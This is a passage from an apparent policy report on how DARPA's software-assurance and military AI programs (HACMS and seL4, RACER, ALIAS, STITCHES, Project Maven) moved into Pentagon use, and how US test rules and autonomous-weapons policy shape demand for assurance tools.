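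Some weaknesses came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. The red team got an air vehicle to leave its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside. It also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the vehicle's software had a poor model of how fast it could slow down. Communications weaknesses remained because DARPA had decided early to exclude many aspects of communications security from the program. People who were not experts in the tools sometimes thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

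Software can match its specification and still fail. Suppose a geofence specification requires a helicopter to start braking when it reaches the boundary. If the helicopter is flying at 30 meters per second and can slow down by 3 meters per second every second, it will stop 150 meters outside its zone even though the code works as specified. The proof would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the specification. Engineers would have to find it by flight testing or by checking whether the specification has the software project the flight path far enough ahead, as Auto GCAS does.

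### What a proof costs

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. The developers spent another nine on the tools they needed for the proof. Figures that Fisher and colleagues collected show how much the effort varies between projects:

| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
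| CertiKOS, for running virtual machines | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| RockSalt, for isolating browser code | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 |
| An encryption routine | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | Not reported |

Most of the systems they surveyed were research prototypes, while seL4 was robust enough for industry. That may explain part of its cost.

Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, compared costs in a talk (Heiser, 2020). His chart appears to put seL4 at about $400 per line of code, or $4 million for 10,000 lines. An earlier kernel of the same family, without a proof, cost $100 to $150 per line. The chart gives $1,000 per line for INTEGRITY, a commercial product from Green Hills. On these figures, a proof makes a kernel about three or four times as expensive as an ordinary one, but less than half as expensive as a conventional high-assurance product. A helicopter program would not have to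 pay for the kernel's proof again, but would have to pay for proofs about its own components.

There appears to be no public figure for the cost per line in 2026, but AI has probably reduced it. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, which builds on seL4, said in the announcement of his seL4 Summit talk (2026) that AI "is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry" and promised to demonstrate what it makes possible. The announcement gives no costs, and Kry10 benefits if customers believe formal methods have become easier. Still, proof suits AI because the proof checker rejects invalid steps, so engineers don't have to trust the model that wrote them. They still have to make sure the specification describes what they want, which is where the red team found some of the remaining weaknesses.

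### CASE, ARCOS and PROVERS

DARPA followed HACMS with programs to make its methods easier to use. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) summarize the aims of several in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*. Researchers in Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) developed tools that help engineers design resistance to attack into a system from the start. Tools from Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) automate the evaluation of evidence about a piece of software, so that officials can decide whether the risk of deploying it is acceptable.

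Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) addresses the shortage of specialists in formal methods. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 in the world. PROVERS researchers are developing tools to help engineers who are not specialists create designs that are easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing a proof after the code changes. Repairs could be frequent in a military program, because the Pentagon's main policy for buying software, which more than 80 programs follow, requires them to deliver working software at least once a year.

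DARPA had eight programs in this portfolio by November 2024, according to its *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024). One of them, Assured Micropatching, repairs software whose source code is missing. In 2024 the Army helped test its tools on a Polaris MRZR, the type of vehicle HRL had used in Assured Autonomy. A red team that had hacked the MRZR could not make it do anything its operator had not approved.

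Large contractors have taken part from the beginning. Boeing rebuilt the Little Bird's software, and Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, developed tools for analyzing the designs of the HACMS vehicles. Collins was still involved in September 2026, when one of its engineers was due to speak at the seL4 Summit. These companies had the skills to offer formal methods in a weapon program, but little reason to add the cost to a bid unless the customer asked for those methods.

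### Where the software went

The seL4 kernel's developers finished their first proof in 2009 and released the code and proofs in July 2014. An independent foundation has supported the kernel since 2020, according to the seL4 Foundation's *History*. In 2021 the original team split up among several organizations, including a university group in Sydney and two companies, Proofcraft and Kry10. seL4 is therefore *released*. People outside the Pentagon maintain it, but the *maintained* level requires a paid owner inside the department, and no public record shows one.

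In the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how to use their tools in small ground robots, self-driving kits for military trucks, shipboard control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each study ended with a report on which tools could help, and some included a demonstration on part of the system. Many DARPA programs never get this close to their potential users.

It is hard to establish how many of these users later adopted the tools. In the May 2026 briefing *Provable Security*, Shull (2026), a senior official in the Pentagon's research office, counted "over 20 successful transitions" to acquisition programs. Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, also reported that some tools had reached programs of record, but described adoption as limited and DARPA's tools as "idling". Mills and colleagues, two of whom were Army officers working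 at DARPA, called the successes "largely unharnessed by the services".

These accounts are compatible if most of the transitions were small. But Shull did not name the programs or define a transition, so nobody outside the department can check whether the programs reached the *used* or *fielded* level. seL4's developers wrote in 2018 that aerospace companies were using the kernel. The program of the seL4 Summit (2026) lists a talk on ten years of seL4 at NCSC, apparently Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Neither source identifies a fielded American military system that contains the kernel.

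Amazon provides clearer evidence of large-scale use. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, said in June 2025 that Amazon's cloud business had tested early technology from HACMS and come to depend on it every day for tasks such as securing data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. HACMS probably deserves only part of the credit, since Amazon's engineers had published an account of their own work with formal methods by 2014. Amazon can also adopt such technology more easily than the Pentagon, because it writes its own software and bears the losses from its own security failures.

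### DARPA's campaign among the services

Congress noticed HACMS soon after it ended. Fisher credits HACMS with prompting a clause in the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act that ordered the Pentagon to study the program's methods. About seven years later, the Senate Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to write "a comprehensive strategy" for moving DARPA's formal methods into production across the force.

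DARPA had already begun its own campaign. In February 2025 it showed its tools to defense officials and companies in Arlington, Virginia. Kathleen Fisher, who had started HACMS and now ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said the department had developed "learned helplessness" about software flaws and spent billions of dollars fixing them after attacks. At a DARPA event that Military Embedded Systems covered, McHenry declared it "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era". A few months later, however, Fisher told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a skilled and well-funded enemy could probably still break in, but would find it much harder.

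The campaign consists mainly of projects that DARPA and the services fund together. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, each project lasts about 24 months and measures the security gained and the cost, time and expertise required. The results will go into a guide for other programs. As in the prototyping programs that GAO reviewed, joint funding gives the services a stake from the start.

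DARPA planned four projects, with the Air Force, the Army, the Navy, and a team from NASA and the Space Force. The first concerns the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone made by General Atomics. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the Air Force would incorporate the tools "on the MQ-9 Reaper". But Oren Edwards, a chief engineer for the Air Force's drones, said the tools would analyze past versions of the Reaper's software, to show whether this finds flaws better than conventional testing. This experiment is useful and much safer than changing an armed drone's current software. If it succeeds, the Air Force will still have to decide whether to apply the tools to the version its crews fly.

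DARPA also planned an "accelerator" for smaller, 18-month projects that pair toolmakers with defense contractors. A red team would attack each system before and after the changes, much as in HACMS.

### The state of the campaign in 2026

No results from the four joint projects appear to be public. Shull's briefing says they run from 2025 to 2028. It also says that a 2025 assessment of one real acquisition that used formal methods found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but the briefing gives no figures and does not name the product.

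The department's strategy was still a draft. Part of it is a scale that would let a program start with cheap methods and add stronger ones where it needs them:

| Level | What a contractor would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's design |
| 2 | A description of every valid input at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate that the code has no memory errors |
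| 4 | Models of the system, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | A full specification, with proofs of security against defined threats |

This is a sensible response to the cost of proof. On the Little Bird, the seL4 kernel would have roughly met level 5 and the Ivory code level 3, while the Linux component would have met neither. A contract that demanded level 5 for every component would have been unaffordable, and the helicopter withstood the attacks without meeting that standard throughout.

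Shull gave four reasons formal methods had been hard to transition. Few people in government or industry have the necessary expertise, and verification specialists have to work closely with the developers. Many officials also believe the methods cost too much and take too long. Finally, no clear policy recognizes or rewards their use.

The lack of a policy matters most for contractors. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would start requiring proofs in their calls for bids, so that companies would have to acquire verification skills to win contracts. By 2026, this had not become normal practice.

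HACMS suggests that technical weakness alone does not explain why assurance research stalls. Program offices had good technical reasons to turn down GARD's defenses, which kept failing against new attacks, and the vision networks in Assured Autonomy, most of which nobody could verify. But seL4 also spread slowly through the Pentagon, even though it had a proof, a demonstration on a real helicopter, free code and companies willing to support it. The incentives of program managers are another likely cause of slow adoption.

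Shull ended the briefing by asking the audience for help working out how the government should write the requirements for a security upgrade to an existing weapon, and how it would know whether the work had succeeded.

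## Capability programs that were handed over: RACER, ALIAS, STITCHES and Maven

Four capability programs help show whether the Pentagon adopts technology that itself performs military tasks faster than it has adopted seL4. If it doesn't, the slow spread of seL4 means little. DARPA developed three of the four. RACER produced software for driving off road, ALIAS produced a system that can fly a helicopter without a crew, and STITCHES produced a tool that translates data between military systems. The fourth, Project Maven, began under the Pentagon's intelligence office as a way to find objects in drone video and grew into the military's flagship AI system for planning operations and strikes.

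| Program | Handover | Recipient | Highest level shown publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | DARPA declared it ready in January 2026 | No military program named | None confirmed for DARPA's own software |
| ALIAS | One helicopter delivered in March 2026 | The Army's research and development command | Maintained |
| STITCHES | July 2021 | The Air Force | Fielded, by the Air Force's account |
| Maven | 2023, and again from March 2026 | A Pentagon intelligence agency, then CDAO | Fielded |

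These programs are well known partly because someone wanted their results, as the Air Force wanted Air Combat Evolution's AI pilots. So they can show how a handover works, but not how often capability research leads to one.

### RACER's off-road driving software

DARPA chose the first three teams for Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) in October 2021. According to DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022), the goal was for combat vehicles to drive themselves over difficult ground fast enough to keep up with crewed ones.

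RACER produced a collection of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can drive any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, without GPS or a prepared map. The software predicts what lies ahead from what it has seen before. *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) compares this to a driver nearing the top of a hill, who doesn't brake because roads rarely end there. The software becomes more cautious when the evidence is ambiguous.

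Program manager Stuart Young said engineers could retrain a model for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. This helps a unit that has to move at short notice, but it makes assurance harder, because engineers would also need a way to test the new version in about a day, and DARPA did not describe one.

Soldiers tried the software twice in late 2025. In October, Army engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, put it on a heavy robotic vehicle carrying a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, cavalry soldiers who play the enemy in exercises at the National Training Center in California used it on smaller vehicles for long-range reconnaissance. Young said human scouts would otherwise have to go 12 to 15 kilometers into enemy territory. A sergeant from the unit said the system was working very well for what they needed.

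DARPA did not report how often a person had to step in. It described the vehicles' speeds only as "mission-relevant", so it is unclear whether the software met the original goal of keeping up with crewed vehicles.

DARPA declared RACER ready for transition on January 14, 2026, but named no program office to take it over. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reported that the Army, the Marine Corps and companies would now decide where the technology fitted. DARPA's announcement, which was partly a pitch to private equity firms, did not explain where to get the software or who would maintain it. The exercises don't meet the definition of *used* either, because no real operation or purchase is known to have depended on them.

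### The companies that grew out of RACER

RACER's results are more likely to reach the field through companies. Overland AI, which Byron Boots and Stephanie Bonk started in 2022 out of a University of Washington robotics laboratory, has made the most progress toward selling to the military. Army Recognition traces the company's technology to RACER and reports that in April 2024 the company received a prototype agreement worth up to $18.6 million to adapt its software for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle program. In August 2025 the Army awarded Overland and two competitors a total of about $15.5 million to put their software on light infantry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*.

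Both of those agreements were for prototypes, but in June 2026 the Marine Corps gave Overland $19.7 million to begin production. GeekWire reported that the company would deliver more than a dozen vehicles, starting in early 2027, to carry supplies to crews that shoot down enemy drones. Defense Daily's *Overland Nabs $20 Million Award To Produce Autonomous Resupply Vehicles* identifies the recipient of the vehicles as the Marine Corps program manager for ground-based air defense.

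Most of the assurance tools lack a named customer like this. The money came from Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies, the fund for small companies with finished products. Overland could use the fund because the researchers had formed a company, raised more than $140 million from investors and turned their work into a product the Marines could buy.

It is hard to tell how much credit RACER deserves, because GeekWire does not report how much of DARPA's software the vehicles contain. Demand for driverless vehicles also extended beyond Overland. Earlier in June, its competitor Forterra won a $92 million Marine Corps production deal as a supplier to Oshkosh Defense. If Overland delivers on time and Marines put the vehicles into service, a descendant of RACER will reach the *fielded* level about six years after the program began.

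### ALIAS and the Army's test helicopter

Young also managed the end of a much older program, the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS). According to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026), the program began more than ten years ago to build a removable kit that could automate much of the flying in existing aircraft. Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin company that makes the Black Hawk, developed its MATRIX flight software under ALIAS.

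In 2022 a Black Hawk flew with nobody on board for the first time, using Sikorsky's MATRIX software. DARPA says the system could handle a whole mission, from preflight checks to landing, and respond to simulated failures. In 2024 DARPA gave Sikorsky a $6 million contract to install MATRIX on the Army's experimental H-60Mx helicopter and begin testing it, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The Army received the aircraft in March 2026.

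The ALIAS handover was more formal than most in the assurance programs. DARPA signed a technology transition agreement with the Army's project manager for utility helicopters, the office responsible for the Black Hawk (DARPA, 2026). The Army Combat Capabilities Development Command now owns the aircraft and will use it as a "flying laboratory". ALIAS therefore meets the definition of *maintained*.

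The helicopter has been delivered for testing but is not yet fielded. Army pilots and engineers still have to test how well people can control it from the ground and how it performs by itself in realistic missions. The results will go to another program, Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler, which is meant to produce a kit for the Army's hundreds of Black Hawks. ALIAS will reach the *used* level if the kit's design is based on these tests, and the *fielded* level only when operational units fly with the kit.

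The delivered aircraft also differs from the simple removable kit DARPA had in mind. The Army describes it as "extensively modified", and an electronic system has replaced its mechanical flight controls. Installing that system on hundreds of older helicopters could be a much larger job than installing a computer. The Army expects the kit to add autonomy faster and for less money than other methods, but its announcement gives no figures.

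Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans* lists autonomy software among the improvements Sikorsky has planned to keep the helicopter in service past 2050. Texas is also sponsoring tests of modified Black Hawks for fighting wildfires. ALIAS therefore has an Army owner, a manufacturer that hopes to sell more of it and a possible civilian market, but after more than ten years its only result in the Army is an experimental helicopter.

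### STITCHES, a software tool without a weapon

DARPA's System-of-Systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems (STITCHES) is software that converts data from one military system's format into another's, so that American and allied forces can share it over existing links. Its handover shows that a program can transition without producing hardware that a service can fly, although the lack of such hardware makes some assurance tools hard to transition.

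In July 2021, Defense Daily reported that STITCHES had become an Air Force program and "fielded system". The Air Force's chief architect, Preston Dunlap, compared it to Google Translate, except that a translation between two formats has to be done only once. If, for example, a radar reports an aircraft's altitude in feet and a command post expects meters, somebody has to establish the conversion, and software can then apply it to every message. Without the conversion, the command post might read 20,000 feet (6,096 meters) as 20,000 meters and place the aircraft more than three times too high.

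The handover took place at an Air Force exercise that tested such connections at ranges in Florida, Nevada and Michigan. Fighters, tankers and Reaper drones took part, and training jets imitated low-flying cruise missiles. The exercise was part of a wider experiment involving all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. Dunlap said STITCHES had helped add satellite images and results from Project Maven to the forces' shared picture of the situation.

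The Air Force's announcement placed STITCHES in an Air Force program, so it is better evidence of transition than a statement that an office has "received" a tool. It is weaker evidence of fielding, because the event with real aircraft was an exercise and Defense Daily names no unit that was using the tool in daily operations at the time. The *fielded* level therefore rests on the Air Force's own description.

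Even so, STITCHES resembles an assurance tool in that it can't attack anything and depends on other organizations' systems to be useful. It also lets software from different developers work together, as does MAITE, the standard that connects JATIC's test tools. But an officer can see the effect of STITCHES immediately, when an aircraft that only one system had detected appears on another system's screen. A test library may be just as valuable when it leads an office to reject a bad model, but nobody in the field sees the failure it prevented.

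### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven is, by almost any measure, the most widely adopted of the four. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because intelligence analysts were spending up to sixteen hours a day watching drone video. Its engineers trained models to detect vehicles, people and other objects and alert the analysts, who then looked more closely.

Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and now heads CDAO's successor, told Congress in May 2026 that this idea was "correct but insufficient". By his account, good models were of little use to analysts who still had to switch between eight screens and copy the results into slides. The Maven team sent engineers to work beside the analysts and built software around how the analysts made decisions.

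The resulting Maven Smart System is mainly a product of the software company Palantir. It combines drone video, satellite images, troop locations and supply records on shared maps. Stanley demonstrated how it can take a user from a detection to a strike:

1. The user confirms something on the map as a detection and moves it into a workflow.
2. The system proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or other weapon could attack the target.
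3. An official chooses one.
4. The user sends the decision onward for action from the same system.

According to Stanley, the people making these choices used to consult eight or nine separate systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024, initially for five combatant commands, and that a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026.

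That is enough to put Maven at the *fielded* level. The ceiling on Palantir's contract is nearly 600 times the $2.2 million award to Kitware for maintaining two of JATIC's toolkits, although the department may spend less.

### What officials claim Maven has done

The strongest claims concern Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in early 2026. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. In September he said the strikes took place over 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That is an average of about 340 targets a day. Stanley also said the software had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours.

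Officials' counts of users appear inconsistent. In May, Stanley reported more than 50,000 users and a fourfold increase. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said the number had grown from about 50,000 in January, before the campaign, to more than 100,000. Both accounts could be true if Stanley measured the increase from an earlier date or counted only some users. The counts also don't measure how often people log in or what decisions depend on the system.

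None of these figures measures accuracy. Stanley did not say in the testimony how many of the 13,000 targets the models had found first, how often a detection was wrong, or how many targets analysts would have found without the software. A faster system could help a commander strike more legitimate targets, but it could also let a commander act on a mistake sooner. The public claims are much stronger evidence that the military relies on Maven than that this reliance is justified.

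### A program of record after years of use

Unusually, Maven had already spread widely when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials on March 9, 2026, to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the new status would include a place in the department's five-year spending plan.

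Palantir had already called Maven "a Program of Record" in a 2024 press release about an earlier handover to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. After an initial period under the intelligence office, the department had split Maven among several organizations, and that agency received part of it in 2023. Feinberg's order covered the wider Smart System and moved its administration from the agency to a CDAO program office. It also moved the contracts to an Army agreement with Palantir and required a study of whether a new command and control office should eventually take over.

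Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that Maven would have grown so fast if it had been a program of record from the start. She thought its success depended on having very little structure. In her view, the main benefit of the new status was that the services would be told to provide training and maintenance. Stanley also said traditional programs of record were built for scale but not for speed, yet he told Congress that Maven should become one.

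Maven's history suggests that research can become useful before it crosses the valley of death. Maven had paying users and a large contract before it had a permanent budget line. But it also had a sponsor in the intelligence office and a task that analysts urgently wanted help with. An assurance tool with neither can't easily put off finding someone to pay for it.

It is unclear whether the department met Feinberg's deadline. He had allowed the research and engineering office to adjust the schedule if any step threatened to disrupt the system's use. From October 1, the Marine Corps opened the system to all authorized personnel in the units its order covered (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). In late November, an anonymous source told Vincent that the program's director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post. Pentagon spokespeople would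 not confirm who was in charge.

### What is public about Maven's testing

Feinberg wrote that program-of-record status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". He may have meant that the existing tests were inadequate, or only that the new program would follow the usual rules. DefenseScoop's reports on the memo do not quote any standard that the models must meet, and Stanley's testimony does not describe any test of the models.

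Maven would be an obvious user of CDAO's assurance work. JATIC's tools test models that recognize objects in images, which was Maven's original task, and CDAO has run both programs. A Maven decision based on JATIC results would be good evidence that the test suite had reached the *used* level, but neither Stanley's testimony nor those reports mention such a decision.

The models may still have been tested. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about Maven, citing operational security, and detailed test results could show an enemy which vehicles the models tend to miss. But a former senior defense official questioned how the department could know the system was secure while moving so quickly.

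The same official said that how much testing Maven needs depends on how it is used. People who review the targets it suggests may catch some of its mistakes, but errors in the maps, the recommendations or the models could have more direct effects if commanders begin to direct attacks from it. The official thought Maven's new status might encourage that change. Testing the image models alone would not cover that use.

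### Capability programs that stalled

Despite strong demand, Maven stalled for a time in a dispute over who should run it. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported that a Pentagon official blamed Congress in October 2022 for holding up the program's division among new owners. The handover to the geospatial agency went ahead the following year.

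Other capability projects don't recover. Funding ended for DARPA's project to keep algae and barnacles off ships' hulls, even though it had an obvious military purpose, since a fouled hull slows a ship and makes it burn more fuel. DARPA counted the project, which involved no AI, as a transition, but GAO counted it as a failure.

The same disagreement could arise over ALIAS. Under the wider definition the department adopted in 2022, handing the Army a test helicopter can count as a transition. If the Army finishes its tests and buys no kits, DARPA could still list ALIAS as a success, even though no operational unit would have flown with it.

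## What military programs must prove about AI, and what tools they buy

A program office has the strongest reason to pay for an assurance tool when it can't field its system without the evidence the tool produces. US rules require the military to test its weapons, and also require senior officials to review some autonomous ones. But the main public rules largely leave each program to decide how to test an AI model and what score is good enough. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has also cut much of the staff of the independent office that judges whether weapons tests are adequate.

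### A duty to test and a duty to reach a standard

Suppose an Army office is buying software that detects incoming drones. The wording of the rule it has to follow would strongly affect what else it buys:

| Rule | Evidence the office needs | Effect on demand for tools |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software in realistic conditions | A report on some trials | It may need no new tool |
| Show with 95 percent confidence that the software detects at least 99 percent of drones | Results from several hundred trials | It needs a cheap way to run many trials |
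| Measure detection under attack with an approved testbed | Results from that testbed | It has to use one particular tool |

Under a bare duty to test, the office might run ten trials. A perfect result would look impressive, but software that misses about a quarter of all drones still has a 5 percent chance of achieving it. If every trial succeeds, the number of trials needed to support a claim is:

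n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence level, R is the claimed detection rate, and the office rounds n up to a whole number. At 95 percent confidence, the office needs 29 trials to claim a rate of 90 percent, 299 for 99 percent and 2,995 for 99.9 percent. The claim holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

Retraining increases the number of trials needed. If the office accepts a new version of the software every month and repeats the whole test each time, the 99 percent standard requires 3,588 trials a year. Few programs could fly that many drones, so they would need simulations and a sound way to reuse earlier results. A numerical standard would therefore create demand for software like JATIC's, which a program could do without if it were only required to test.

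### The directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known special rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012, and the current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed vehicles that people operate remotely or from on board. The department explained that all weapons need extensive testing and review, and that the directive adds a review by senior officials before the development and deployment of any autonomous weapon that isn't exempt.

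The 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15. Breaking Defense reported that it added a decision flowchart and a working group to help programs through the process, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The outlet also reported that an official stressed at the release that the new version did not prohibit any particular weapon.

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a June 2026 letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego summarized the directive's conditions. A weapon must work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to stop it and be "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". GARD studied this kind of robustness, but the phrase sets no numerical threshold. A program might offer results from Armory, a red-team exercise or a written argument, and the reviewers would have to judge whether that was enough.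 The directive therefore gives programs a reason to want robustness tools but doesn't guarantee that they will buy any particular one.

It also applies only to weapons, while much military AI just advises the people who use them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the department adopted the new definition this would require, software such as Maven might need the same review as an armed drone.

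The directive's status is uncertain. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried revision would shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

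The administration justified annual reviews by saying that AI was changing quickly, which is reasonable. Regular revision could even strengthen the directive, for example by adding tests for weaknesses unknown in 2023. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and recommended tighter definitions instead of a full rewrite. No revised version appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether the 2023 text still governs.

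### Test policy and the software pathway

Most weapons go through two kinds of testing. Developmental testers check whether a system is safe to operate and meets its technical specifications and contract. Operational testers then check whether ordinary service members can use it to accomplish a mission in conditions close to combat. The program office writes the master test plan, which contains the thresholds the system must meet.

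The department issued its general test policy, Instruction 5000.89, in 2020. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, noted that the instruction did not discuss AI and so offered AI programs guiding principles but no definitive guidance (*Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems*, 2023).

Many AI programs could instead use the software acquisition pathway, which requires working software at least once a year. According to the committee in 2023, programs on this pathway needed a test strategy, but they were exempt from the department's usual process for approving requirements and didn't count as major acquisition programs. In the fiscal 2020 authorization act, Congress had also required the department to build testing into software development. These rules require programs to consider testing early, but not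 to measure robustness or use any particular tool.

The department had probably not changed its test policies much by mid-2026. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for updating them. It wanted programs to involve testers when planning a purchase, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of their systems and keep asking users for feedback. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Eight months later it had not addressed any of them, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

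### What the National Academies found in 2023

The same committee studied how the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, tested AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the department had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this." The few projects the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, had added AI to fielded systems outside the normal acquisition process.

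The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) had not published department-wide guidance on testing AI. The line between developmental and operational testing was also unclear for AI. An aircraft normally finishes developmental testing before operational testing begins, but an AI model may meet conditions in operation that its training data didn't include, and engineers then have to retrain and retest it while it is in service.

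The committee also found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had enough authority to change how the whole department tested AI. In 2022 the Air Force had made one of its test commanders chief of AI test and operations, but that officer could not order the changes the committee thought necessary. The committee recommended appointing a general or senior civilian with money and staff for the job. It judged the Air Force no further behind than most government organizations.

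An official from DOT&E told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be" even on machine learning, and that the office's proven test designs were not enough for AI. The official also asked how much testing is enough. The committee agreed with DOT&E's recommendation that AI systems with safety-critical or other critical missions should have an operational test before every substantive update reaches the field, especially if the systems could kill or lead directly to killing. The test could be short and take place in a realistic simulation. Later versions would usually need less testing than earlier ones, depending on how much the developers had changed.

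This approach could create steady demand for software that tests models automatically. But it was a recommendation, and the committee judged that DOT&E lacked the resources and expertise to carry out its plans across the department. For example, DOT&E intended to study how well AI systems withstood attacks, as it already did with computer networks, but it had no red teams for AI. DARPA later started SABER to help fill this gap.

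A draft revision of the military's system safety standard went further than most of these policies. It was to include an "AI criticality index" that would determine how rigorously engineers had to check the software. A program whose AI could cause a fatal accident would have to check it more rigorously than one whose AI sorted maintenance records. The index still might not require a particular tool or score, but a program office could no longer treat a minimal test as sufficient in every case.

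### Responsible AI and the January 2026 strategy

AI programs also come under the department's policy on Responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, traces the policy to ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. A 2022 plan turned these principles into 64 pieces of work, such as building tools and training staff. CDAO provided central guidance, while the services and defense agencies did most of the work and had to find their own people and money for it. Whether a program bought an assurance tool could therefore depend on what its service was willing to pay for.

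In January 2026, the Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy that prioritized speed. It called for a wartime footing and an "AI first" fighting force, set new timelines, and required the department to measure how AI affects its missions. According to GAO, it specified that Responsible AI should use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. It made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models.

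These instructions meet a real need, because a commander can't depend on a model whose supplier may forbid a lawful use. But they cover what the supplier permits and how the model answers, which doesn't establish that a model will recognize a vehicle in fog. The order to measure effects on missions is more relevant to assurance, because an unreliable model should eventually perform badly, but those results may come only after troops have begun to depend on the model.

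The department and GAO disagree more about how to adopt AI quickly than about whether to do so. The department argued in its 2022 plan that Responsible AI would speed up adoption by overcoming uncertainty and hesitation. GAO made much the same argument in 2026, writing that responsible development would let troops adopt AI quickly and confidently. The history of Auto GCAS supports this view, since pilots switched off the warning systems they didn't trust. But Maven spread very quickly with little public evidence of its accuracy, so users don't always wait for assurance.

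The office responsible for overseeing the policy had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI to CDAO that month. GAO recommended that CDAO address the staff shortage and define roles in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI.

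GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. Four said none of their system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases can't show how common these gaps are among all 378, and a system without a matching requirement may still have passed useful tests. But an office with no such requirement has less reason to buy a tool to meet it, and a run-time monitor is little use if nobody has decided who should respond to its alarms.

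### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York air defense gun. The office reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so a service can't suppress its conclusions. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, no weapon can legally go into full production without the office's approval.

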